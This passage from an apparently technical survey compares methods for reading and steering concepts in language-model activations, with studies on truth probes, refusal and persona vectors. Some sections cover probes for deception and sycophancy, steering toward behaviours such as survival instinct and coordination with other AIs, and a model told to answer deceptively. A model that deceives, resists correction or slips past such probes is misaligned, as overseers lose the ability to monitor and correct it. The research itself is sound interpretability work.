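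One study computed a difference in means at each location in the model and measured how much steering with it raised the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The effect grew towards the middle of the model, peaked at about layer 13, and then declined. The residual stream at the end of the layer generally gave the best results.

The additive structure of the model offers an explanation. Averaging is linear, so the difference in means in the residual stream is itself a running total:

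$$\delta_\ell = \delta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\delta_k^{\text{attn}} + \delta_k^{\text{ff}}\big).$$

Here $\delta_0$ comes from the embeddings, and the other terms are the differences in means of the attention and feedforward outputs. A vector from the attention output at layer 13 is one term of this sum, so it leaves out everything the first twelve layers contributed to the contrast.

Im and Li compared their steering methods at layer 13, which they had chosen from a sweep that used only the difference in means. This may have slightly favoured that method, since PCA or a classifier might have done better at another layer.

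The best layer also depends on the concept and the model. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements began to separate in the early middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B, but that this happened later for more complicated statements, such as two claims joined by "and". Davarmanesh and colleagues found that attention to the instruction was usually strongest between layers 5 and 20 in Llama-3.1-8B. In larger models, it was usually concentrated in a smaller share of the layers, nearer the start in Llama and nearer the end in Qwen. The middle of the model is a sensible place to start, but finding the best layer still requires testing others.

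### Directions rotate between layers

Each layer adds something to $\delta_\ell$, which can change its direction as well as its length. In the earlier example, the truth directions for city statements and their negations went from opposed in early layers to aligned in later ones. Gilg and colleagues found that their probes from the early layers of Gemma-3-27B were close to perpendicular to those from later layers. The direction was more stable from about layer 26, with cosines of at least 0.5 between any two of the later layers they tested and 0.8 between neighbouring ones.

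Henry measured this rotation for 17 concepts in 29 models, 493 combinations in all. At each layer he computed the difference in means and divided its length by a measure of the spread within the classes. This separation score rises and falls across the layers. Henry split the layers into regions at the low points between peaks, which gave an average of 2.21 regions per combination, and treated each region as a place where the concept forms. He then took the cosine between the directions at the first and last layers of each region.

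The mean cosine was 0.285, and 91.5% of combinations were below 0.5. Most of the direction at the end of a region is therefore new. If the layers in between had kept the original difference and only added a perpendicular vector, that vector would have to be 3.4 times as long as the original difference to give this mean cosine.

Noise alone would also lower the cosine. As a baseline, Henry used the split-half check, which gave a mean of 0.970 in seven models, but he measured this only at the layer where separation peaks. Estimates from the first layer of a region are probably noisier, so the right baseline here is lower than 0.970 by an unknown amount.

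Noise in the estimates is unlikely to explain the whole effect. If the true direction didn't rotate and the errors at the two layers were independent, the expected cosine would be about $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the agreements between independent estimates at the first and last layers. With $r_2 = 0.970$, a cosine of 0.285 requires $r_1 \approx 0.08$, which would be extremely low. Noise could matter more in the regions that start at the model's first layer, where the last token has had little opportunity to gather information from the text.

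The average also depends on how the model is divided into regions, because longer regions leave more room for rotation. The largest change between neighbouring layers depends much less on the division. It averaged 0.380, where zero means no rotation, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.62 between one layer and the next. A vector extracted at one layer may therefore be a poor choice for another, even a nearby one.

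Henry proposed using the layer just after the region ends, when the rotation is over, which he calls the handoff layer. If a region runs to the end of the model, he uses the last layer. To test this, he removed the concept's direction at these layers and measured how far apart the classes still were at the final layer. This reduced the separation more than removing the direction at the peaks did in 341 of the 493 combinations (69%).

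But a handoff layer is never shallower than its peak, and removing a direction close to the end leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild the difference. Henry therefore compared the handoff layers with the same number of other layers at similar depths. The handoff layers did better in only 263 combinations (53%), no better than chance. An earlier version of this control favoured the handoff layers in 94.5% of cases, but it removed the direction at several layers on one side of the comparison and at only one on the other.

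The corrected control isn't perfect, since most of the comparisons had to use at least one layer inside a region, but it still leaves little reason to think that the handoff layer is special. The results support reading at a fairly late layer, after the separation peak. They are based only on separation within the activations, so they don't show which layer is best for changing the model's output.

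### Reading and steering favour different layers

A concept can be read at any layer where a linear score can detect it. Information written into the residual stream often stays there, so reading can work well long after the model has finished using the concept. Steering, however, depends on how the remaining layers respond to the change. If the model has already used the information at that position, changing it has little effect. Steering at very early layers can also work poorly, because later layers may not respond to the direction or may compute the concept again from the text.

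Gilg and colleagues' probes for Gemma-3-27B predicted preferences best at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23. Im and Li's layer 13 result also concerns steering, so that layer may not be the best one for a detector. A later section covers measurements that predict which layers will work well for steering. Without such a measurement, the safest approach is to run two sweeps over the layers, one scored by detection and the other by the model's behaviour.

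### Choosing the layer and position on separate data

Choosing the layer on separate data, as advised earlier, matters even more when the token position must also be chosen, because 32 layers and four tokens give 128 candidates. If twenty candidates all have a true accuracy of 75% and each is tested on its own sample of 100 examples, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, and the best of the twenty will score about 83% on average. Directions from neighbouring layers tend to misclassify the same examples, so the best score is less inflated in practice. When comparing methods, researchers should choose a layer for each one using the same selection data.

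The steering experiment by Gilg and colleagues shows how hard it can be to keep selection and test data separate. They chose layer 23 using 50 pairs of tasks and tested it on 150 separately sampled pairs. Two pairs were in both sets, and 38 of the test pairs contained at least one task from the first set. They also extended the range of steering strengths after looking at the test results, so they describe that range as exploratory.

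## Experiments on whether reading directions also control

A direction can predict a concept almost perfectly even if the model never uses it. High accuracy shows only that activations along the direction correlate with the concept. To find out whether the model relies on the direction, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

Zou and colleagues proposed four tests for a concept direction:

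| Test | What the researcher does | What success supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | Classifies new examples with the direction, including examples unlike the training data | Activations along the direction vary with the concept |
| Manipulation | Adds or subtracts the direction and compares the output with a baseline | Moving along the direction changes behaviour |
| Termination | Removes the component along the direction and measures how far performance falls | The direction is necessary |
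| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, restores only the component along the direction, and measures how much performance returns | The direction is sufficient |

The first three tests correspond to reading, steering and ablation. Recovery resembles rescue experiments in genetics, where researchers disable a gene and then put it back.

Recovery is harder than it sounds, because the researcher has to remove more than the direction being tested. If we ablate only $v$ and then restore the component along $v$, we get

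$$\Big[h - \frac{v^\top h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}v\Big] + \frac{v^\top h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}v = h.$$

Removing a vector's component from an activation and then adding it back gives the original activation, so every vector would pass this recovery test, including a random one. The test is informative only if a different method first removes all information about the concept from the activations. Zou and colleagues mostly ran correlation and manipulation tests, and their fullest comparison added termination but not recovery.

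### The utility experiment

That comparison used LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and the pairs of utility scenarios from the template test. Zou and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and varied only the method for computing a direction from the activations.

For the correlation test, they classified held-out scenarios. For manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off midway and had the model write 40 more tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier scored both continuations, and the direction succeeded if the continuation with it added was more positive. For termination, they projected the direction out and measured the drop in accuracy.

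Logistic regression read utility most accurately, but adding or subtracting its direction had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. The difference in means did well on all three tests and was the best method overall. PCA and k-means also had a clear effect in each test. K-means sorts unlabelled activations into two clusters and subtracts one centre from the other. A direction computed from a single pair of opposed prompts was good for both reading and steering (the manipulation test), but removing it (the termination test) caused no noticeable drop in accuracy.

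This was an early result on one concept and one model. The manipulation test used sentiment as a stand-in for utility, so a vector that only made the text more cheerful would pass. The termination test favours the difference in means, because removing $\delta$ leaves linear classifiers no better than a constant guess on the data used to compute it. If the accuracy after removal came from a linear classifier at the same layer, a large drop was almost guaranteed. This bias doesn't affect the finding that logistic regression failed to steer.

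Zou and colleagues' experiments on TruthfulQA also show a gap between reading and control. Adding a fixed honesty vector raised the accuracy of the 7B chat model's own answers from 31.0% to 34.1% and the 13B model's from 35.9% to 42.4%, while reading achieved up to 58.9% and 54.2%. They computed the reading and steering vectors from different prompts, so these results don't show how well the same vector works for both reading and steering.

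Computing a new vector for each question worked much better. The method ran the same question with instructions to answer truthfully and then untruthfully, and added the difference between the activations. Accuracy rose to 47.9% and 54.0%, but this took more than three times as much computation. Much of the difference between truthful and untruthful answers therefore seems to depend on the question, and a single fixed vector misses that part.

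### Changing how a model labels statements

Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth directions could make LLaMA-2 models label false statements as true and true ones as false. Each prompt contained two labelled examples about the meanings of Spanish words, followed by a new statement and the words "This statement is:". They added or subtracted a direction at the end of the new statement, where their patching experiments had located information about that statement. Most of the directions came from other kinds of statement, such as claims about cities.

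They measured the result with the normalised indirect effect (NIE). Let $PD$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" as the next token. Its average is $PD^+$ for true statements, $PD^-$ for false ones, and $PD^-_*$ for false ones after steering. Then

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}.$$

If the averages were 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and steering raised the false-statement average to 0.3, the NIE would be 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. An NIE of 0 means steering had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. For true statements, $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ swap roles.

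| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
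| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference in means had a much larger effect than logistic regression for every training set, even though the truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the gap was small for the truth directions, and logistic regression did slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false when trained on either set of city statements. The 13B results are good evidence that about equally accurate directions can differ greatly in their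 effect, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the model.

Changing the training data for a single method also improved accuracy while weakening control. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model it reduced the NIE of the difference in means from 0.71 to 0.26 in one direction and from 0.79 to 0.53 in the other. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and had no explanation.

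The 70B results are also lopsided. Logistic regression could turn true statements false almost completely, but it closed only 54–61% of the gap when turning false statements true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) reports that, in 16 models, truth and falsehood aren't symmetric in the activations, and that statements that are neither true nor false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" (both places are invented), have a signal of their own. If this is right, removing the evidence for a statement differs from adding evidence against it, and the two interventions needn't work equally well. This may explain the lopsided results, but nobody has tested it on these interventions.

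### A direction from likely text

The direction that Marks and Tegmark computed from likely and unlikely text is generally a poor truth detector, as discussed in the section on prompts. But when computed as a difference in means, it scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, higher than any logistic-regression probe trained on true and false statements.

The choice of test statements probably explains part of this, because truth and text probability nearly coincide among the Spanish statements. Pushing the model towards "likely" might make it answer "TRUE" without changing anything specific to truth. The direction also read truth well on these statements.

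Negated statements would make a better test, because truth and probability are negatively correlated in them. A truth direction should still make the model treat false statements as true, while a probability direction should do this less well or even have the opposite effect. Without such a test, a high NIE on the Spanish statements is weak evidence that a vector represents truth.

### Shifts of different lengths

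Before steering, Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would shift the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. This gives the vectors different lengths, so the comparison between methods may be less fair than it seems.

Take a probe with weights $w$, and let the shift be $\theta = \kappa w$. The scaling requires the probe to give $\mu_- + \theta$ and $\mu_+$ the same score:

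$$w^\top(\mu_- + \kappa w) = w^\top\mu_+.$$

Subtracting $w^\top\mu_-$ from both sides gives $\kappa\lVert w\rVert^2 = w^\top\delta$, so

$$\theta = \frac{w^\top\delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad \lVert\theta\rVert = |\cos(w,\delta)|\,\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

The shift is the projection of $\delta$ onto the probe's direction $w$. For the difference in means, $w = \delta$, so the shift is $\delta$. For any other probe, the shift is shorter, with length $|\cos(w,\delta)|$ times that of $\delta$.

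In the earlier two-feature example, $\delta = (2, 0)$ and the probe approaches $w = (0.8, -0.6)$. The scaled shift is $(1.28, -0.96)$, with length 1.6 instead of 2. It moves the activation 1.28 along the concept, 64% as far as $\delta$ does. This fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\delta$, because the scaled shift is both shorter than $\delta$ and tilted away from it, and each reduces the movement by a factor of the cosine.

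Cosines in real models can be much lower. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments, the median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 or less, and the pattern was nearly parallel to $\delta$. At a cosine of 0.30, a shift scaled in this way would be about 30% as long as $\delta$ and cover about 9% of the distance along it.

This could account for much of the gap in the 13B model. Suppose the model responds only to movement along $\delta$, and in proportion to it. With directions from city statements, logistic regression had 17% and 21% of the effect of the difference in means, and a cosine of 0.41–0.46 between the two directions would produce those ratios. Making the vectors equally long would then raise logistic regression to 41–46% of the effect. The difference in means would still have the larger effect, but by a factor of a little over two instead of five or six. The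 real cosine may differ, and the response is surely not perfectly linear, so this calculation shows only how much the scaling could matter.

The scaling is suited to testing whether a probe's score measures the degree of truth the model assigns to a statement. If it does, raising the score by the right amount should change the label. In the 13B model, raising the logistic-regression score mostly failed to change the label. To find out which direction steers better, one should instead match the vectors' lengths or tune each vector's strength separately.

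### A partial reproduction

Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these interventions in *MURANO* to demonstrate their software for interpretability experiments. They used LLaMA-2-13B and the difference-in-means direction from statements about cities and their negations. The NIE was 0.88 for false statements and 0.98 for true ones, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97.

The reproduction didn't repeat the intervention with logistic regression, so it confirms that the difference in means has a strong effect, but not that the effect is stronger than that of logistic regression. It did compare the two methods' accuracies on six datasets with two training sets. These accuracies differed from the original ones by up to about 10.5 percentage points.

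The intervention adds the same vector at two token positions in each of seven layers, from 8 to 14. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so by layer 14 the activation at each position may have moved by about seven times $\delta$, unless the layers in between cancel some of it. An NIE close to 1 therefore doesn't mean that a single shift of $\delta$ was enough.

### Seven behaviours in Llama 2

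Im and Li compared the methods on a wider range of behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For multiple-choice questions, they used validation data to choose each vector's multiplier, from 0.5 to 3, and measured the average probability of the intended answer. For open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how strongly each response showed the behaviour, and they calculated the average rating with the vector added minus the average with it subtracted. They looked separately at multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already preferred the intended answer. The table gives the difference in means first and the classifier second.

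| Behaviour | Probability of intended answer (%) | Open-ended difference in rating | Change on already-correct questions (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 / 41.7 | 0.22 / −0.10 | −9.1 / +8.8 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 / 79.5 | 2.28 / 7.58 | −44.4 / +10.7 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision-theory puzzle) | 65.1 / 54.0 | 2.66 / 0.09 | −6.6 / +12.4 |
| Refusal | 87.5 / 79.2 | 0.40 / 0.00 | −33.5 / +2.6 |
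| Self-awareness | 64.9 / 40.3 | 0.76 / 0.00 | −20.8 / +1.4 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 / 43.1 | 0.89 / 1.46 | −53.3 / +7.4 |
| Wealth-seeking | 63.8 / 55.8 | 0.44 / 2.52 | −24.0 / +9.8 |

In the multiple-choice tests, the difference in means performed best on all seven behaviours, including when the aim was to make the intended answer less likely. Im and Li conclude that it is the best method, which agrees with their theorem.

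The open-ended results are less favourable to the difference in means. It did better on four behaviours and the classifier on three, but the classifier had the larger average effect over all seven, 1.65 points against 1.09, mostly because of corrigibility. For every behaviour, the classifier also helped on already-correct questions, while the difference in means did harm.

That harm is hard to reconcile with the overall results. For corrigibility, a drop of 44 points leaves the already-correct questions at 56% or lower. The overall average could then be 85.7% only if less than a third of the questions were already correct, which seems low for this model. Im and Li may have used different multipliers in the two tests. Either way, a vector that improves the average result can substantially worsen results on questions the model already answered correctly.

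The open-ended measure can also hide odd behaviour. For refusal, the responses scored 10 with the difference in means added and 9.6 with it subtracted, but the table shows only the 0.4 gap between these scores. With the PCA vectors, which probably did very little, the responses scored about 4.5 either way. So both adding and subtracting the difference in means seem to have increased refusal, or at least produced text that GPT-4 rated as refusal.

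Vector length again complicates the comparison. Im and Li scaled the classifier's vector to one standard deviation of the activations along it. If two equally large classes separate cleanly, this is about half the distance between the class means in that direction, or $\frac{1}{2}|\cos(w,\delta)|\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. Even with the maximum multiplier, the classifier's vector would then shift activations at most about half as far as the difference in means could. Im and Li noticed this effect in their plot for corrigibility, where the two directions were similar but the classifier's vector was much shorter.

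The multiple-choice tests may therefore mostly compare a strong push with a weak one. A weak push would also explain why the classifier did no harm on already-correct questions. It doesn't explain why the classifier won in open-ended generation, a result that is more impressive because its vector is shorter.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both reading and control at a much larger scale. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Every method had 144 training examples for each concept and layer, half of them containing the concept.

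The detection test included some difficult negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers added the vector. A language model then gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

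| Method | Detection (mean AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means and the linear probe were equally good detectors, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high for steering. LAT and PCA were far worse than the probe at detection but slightly better at steering. Ranking these methods by AUC would therefore have been a poor guide to how well they steered.

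This comparison treats vector length more fairly than the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues scaled the vectors in the table to length one and tried 14 strengths for each method and concept, choosing the best on half of the instructions and computing the final score on the other half. But they multiplied each strength by the largest activation along the vector, so the range of strengths still differed between methods. A probe gives little weight to directions with a lot of variance, so its largest activations are probably smaller, and its range would then end at weaker shifts. If the best strength for the probe was beyond that range, its score is too low.

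The results for PCA and LAT are little evidence of how well paired-difference PCA works with matched pairs, which might have done much better. The PCA here used only positive examples, and LAT used random pairs. As an earlier section showed, random pairing on its own gives nearly the same directions as PCA on single activations.

A method could also score high on detection while capturing little of a concept's meaning. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914. In the training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses and the Gemma models wrote the negative ones, so a direction could pick up differences between the models' writing. Those differences would help a method predict the training labels without making it better at adding the concept to Gemma's answers.

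Wu and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They first used the feature whose existing description matched the concept, then the feature with the highest AUC on the training data. The second method raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Sparse autoencoders use separate vectors for detecting a feature and for writing it back into the activations, so better detection didn't have to improve steering.

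ReFT-r1 gave the best control of the activation-based methods in the table. It trains a vector both to detect the concept and to make the model produce text containing it. Its detection score is no higher than the probe's, so the gain in control presumably came from training directly on the output. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked even better. The difference in means, the best of the three main methods, scored only 0.239 out of 2, which is weak control for practical purposes.

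### What counts as control

Steering can change a model's judgment of a text without changing what the model writes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* measured both effects in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. To measure the effect on judgment, the researchers steered the model's activations on a transcript and asked the model whether the transcript showed the behaviour. They used the NIE, with "YES" and "NO" in place of "TRUE" and "FALSE". To measure the effect on writing, they steered the model while it wrote its own replies and had another language model rate them.

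The study compared the difference in means and logistic regression, both averaged over tokens, with a logistic probe that learned which tokens to attend to. Logistic regression detected high-stakes situations in unfamiliar conversations better than the difference in means did, with an AUC of 0.774 against 0.737. But at twice the standard shift, the difference in means had the higher NIE, at 1.34 against 0.32. Deception showed the same pattern on data like the training set, with an NIE of 1.53 for the difference in means and 0.13 for logistic regression.

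These large changes in judgment mostly did not carry over to the replies. On the unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, the difference in means raised the rating only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings for deception also barely changed on either unfamiliar dataset. The replies changed most clearly on high-stakes prompts similar to the training data, where the difference in means raised the rating from 4.08 to 7.54 and the other two methods raised it to about 5.3.

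The researchers report that sycophancy reversed the usual pattern, with the difference in means reading best and the attention-based probe steering best. But the steering result depends on the measure. On unfamiliar maths questions, the attention-based probe raised the NIE to 0.77, while the difference in means lowered it to −0.92 at the standard shift. Judged by the model's replies, however, the difference in means had the strongest effect, as usual. At that same shift, it raised the replies' sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.42, and no other direction had a comparable effect. It also made the replies much less coherent, lowering their coherence rating to 4.17.

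The study never steered with the difference in means that read sycophancy best, which came from the last token. The researchers also scaled their directions as Marks and Tegmark did, so the logistic-regression shifts were shorter. The sweep went up to twice the standard shift, but this makes up for the shorter length only if the logistic-regression direction has a fairly high cosine with $\delta$. At a cosine of 0.3, the doubled shift would be only 60% as long as $\delta$.

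### Directions that do both

Some directions work well for both reading and control. The best-known example is refusal, which Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 to be mediated by a single direction in many chat models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published another example, persona vectors. They computed mean differences for traits such as sycophancy, then used the same vectors to monitor the traits and to strengthen or weaken them. Because persona vectors are differences in means, these results don't show whether a probe's weights can control a model.

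Gilg and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. On new tasks, their preference probe's predictions for Gemma-3-27B correlated with the measured preferences at 0.867. The correlation was still 0.834 when the training data included no tasks of the kind being tested. They then offered the model two tasks, added the probe's direction to the tokens of one and subtracted it from the tokens of the other.

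The shift was at most 6% of the average length of an activation. Across that range, the model went from choosing the favoured task about 1% of the time to about 99%. A random direction of the same length had no effect, so disturbing the activations was not enough to produce the result. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign.

This is a clear counterexample to the idea that probe weights are useful only for reading. The choice of scale may have helped. Gilg and colleagues set the strength relative to the length of the activations, not by how far the probe's score moved, so a low cosine with the mean difference couldn't make the shift too short. They also tested a choice between two tasks, which is easier to change than the content of a long reply. They didn't compare the probe with a difference in means, which might have worked just as well at a smaller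 strength.

Steering only one of the two tasks had less even effects. When both tasks were benign, subtracting the direction strongly enough made the model avoid the steered task completely, but adding it made the model only slightly more likely to choose that task. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already rates most ordinary tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise the rating. Testing only addition would have made the direction look much less effective than it was.

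The direction also worked when the prompt told the model to play a different character. The probe scored harmful tasks an average of 4.52 lower than matched benign ones with the usual assistant, but 1.15 higher with an evil character. A probe trained on a separate text encoder's output didn't reverse like this, so the content of the conversation alone doesn't easily explain the change. Steering with the original direction moved the choices of six characters from about 5% to about 95% on average. In open-ended replies, adding the direction seemed to make the evil character more evil, so the same vector can push a model towards very different behaviour depending on the prompt.

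## Why a direction can read a concept without controlling it

Reading and control depend on different things. How well a direction $v$ reads a concept depends on how activations vary along it. Whether adding $v$ changes the output depends on the later layers. Let $m(h)$ be a measure of the output, such as the logit of "TRUE" minus the logit of "FALSE". For a small multiplier,

$$m(h + \alpha v) \approx m(h) + \alpha\, g^\top v,$$

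where $g$ is the gradient of $m$ at the activation $h$. The difference in means, PCA and logistic regression all use only activations and labels, so none of them knows anything about $g$. A direction can separate the classes perfectly and still have $g^\top v$ close to zero. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this happens.

### A good filter can be a bad shift

In the two-feature example, the concept lies along $(1, 0)$, the nuisance feature lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the probe approaches $(0.8, -0.6)$, which cancels the nuisance when we read with it. When we add the same vector to an activation, we get

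$$(0.8, -0.6) = 1.25\,(1, 0) - 0.75\,(0.6, 0.8).$$

So each copy adds 1.25 of the concept and removes 0.75 of the nuisance feature. Turning a negative example into a positive one takes 1.6 copies, which also lowers the nuisance feature by 1.2. Adding $\delta = (2, 0)$ raises the concept by the same amount without changing the nuisance feature.

The side effect grows as the angle between the probe and the concept widens. If their cosine is $k$, a unit step along the probe adds $1/k$ of the concept and removes $\sqrt{1-k^2}/k$ of the nuisance features. At $k = 0.30$, the median cosine that Mehrafarin and Konstas found between weights and patterns in LLaMA, the step adds 3.3 and removes 3.2. The step is then a small difference between two large changes, and ordinary text may never produce that combination.

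This explains side effects better than a total lack of effect. If the later layers read the concept with the same filter as the probe, a unit step along the probe raises their reading by 1.25, more than a unit step along the concept does. If they project onto $(1, 0)$ instead, the step still raises the reading by 0.8. Marks and Tegmark's logistic-regression shifts closed the whole gap in the probe's score but mostly failed to change the labels in the 13B model, so apparently either its later layers read truth in some other way or the changes in other features interfered.

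### Matching the two vectors with a different inner product

At the model's final step, the relation between reading and steering vectors can be worked out exactly. The probability of the next token $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda^\top\gamma(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the final activation and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's unembedding vector, its row in the matrix that produces the logits. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept $W$ by pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". They assume that the unembedding vectors in every pair differ by a positive multiple of one vector, $\bar\gamma_W$. Then

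$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) \propto \lambda^\top\bar\gamma_W,$$

so $\bar\gamma_W$ is the ideal reading vector. A steering vector $\bar\lambda_W$ has a different job. It should raise these odds without changing the odds for any concept $Z$ that can vary independently, such as English versus French, which requires $\bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_Z = 0$. The reading vector usually fails this condition.

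Park and colleagues show that the two vectors match under any inner product that makes independent concepts perpendicular. Their main example uses the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary and gives

$$\bar\lambda_W \propto \operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_W.$$

A reading vector therefore steers cleanly without any correction only if it is an eigenvector of $\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)$. The conversion resembles the one from filters to patterns, which also multiplies the weights by a matrix. There the matrix comes from activations on a dataset, while here it comes from the vocabulary. In the two-feature example, the matrix

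$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

does this job, since it turns $(0.8, -0.6)$ into $(0.8, 0)$, which lies along the concept.

We can't determine the right inner product from the model's outputs. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, we can multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final activation by $A^{-\top}$ without changing any of the probabilities. This does change the angles, so a large angle between a reading vector and a steering vector depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

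Applying this to the concepts people usually want to steer has some problems. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that truthfulness has no single-token pairs, and that "king" and "queen" could equally well stand for words beginning with k and q. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicular concepts seen in this line of work turn up almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't, so finding them is weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning.

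Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, revise the account. They call adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch", because the weights are a rule for turning activations into scores and not a displacement. Their alternative, dual steering, takes small steps $\Delta\lambda$ that satisfy

$$\operatorname{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon w,$$

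where the covariance now weights each token by its current probability. They prove that, among all activations with a given probe score, the one whose output distribution is closest to the original lies on this path, provided a closest one exists.

In an experiment that steered verbs towards the third person in Gemma-3-4B, adding the vector directly moved a lot of probability to unrelated tokens such as "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Both methods brought the probability of the target concept close to 1, so this experiment, too, shows side effects rather than a failure of control. It used differences in means as probes, not logistic-regression weights, and steered only at the final layer.

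### Information the model doesn't use

A model's activations can carry information that later layers ignore. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) looked for such information inside a truth probe. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true, and used a direction that separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features, each with a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$.

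They ranked the features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, $|w^\top d_i|$, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. They then removed small sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
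| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | Complete |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features the output is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features best aligned with the probe changed its score more than the features high on both lists did, but flipped half as many answers. Some of what the probe reads therefore has little effect on the model's answers, but the probe direction as a whole does affect them, since removing it flipped 18.1%. The 16 features in the second row were chosen for their contribution to the score, taking into account how strongly they fire, and they changed both the score and the behaviour the most. That result fits poorly with the idea that reading a concept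 is separate from controlling it. The alignment ranking probably did badly because it ignores $f_i$, and removing a feature that is hardly ever active can't have much effect.

Removing the features high on both lists flipped some of the model's answers but didn't make it honest. In a run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues also left a logistic-regression probe out of the main analysis because its most important features depended on the regularization penalty. Its top 30 features under a strong penalty barely overlapped with those under no penalty.

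### Detecting entities that don't exist

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a clearer failure of control in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it about 50 invented entities ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

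The difference in means also separated the groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and make things up more often. Its cosine with a direction that produces refusals was −0.06. Using a filter as a shift can't explain this, because the difference in means is already a pattern. Galeone and colleagues suggest that it captured differences in how the prompts were built. If they are right, the problem comes from the contrast between the prompts, and the model may use its knowledge of the entity along some other direction.

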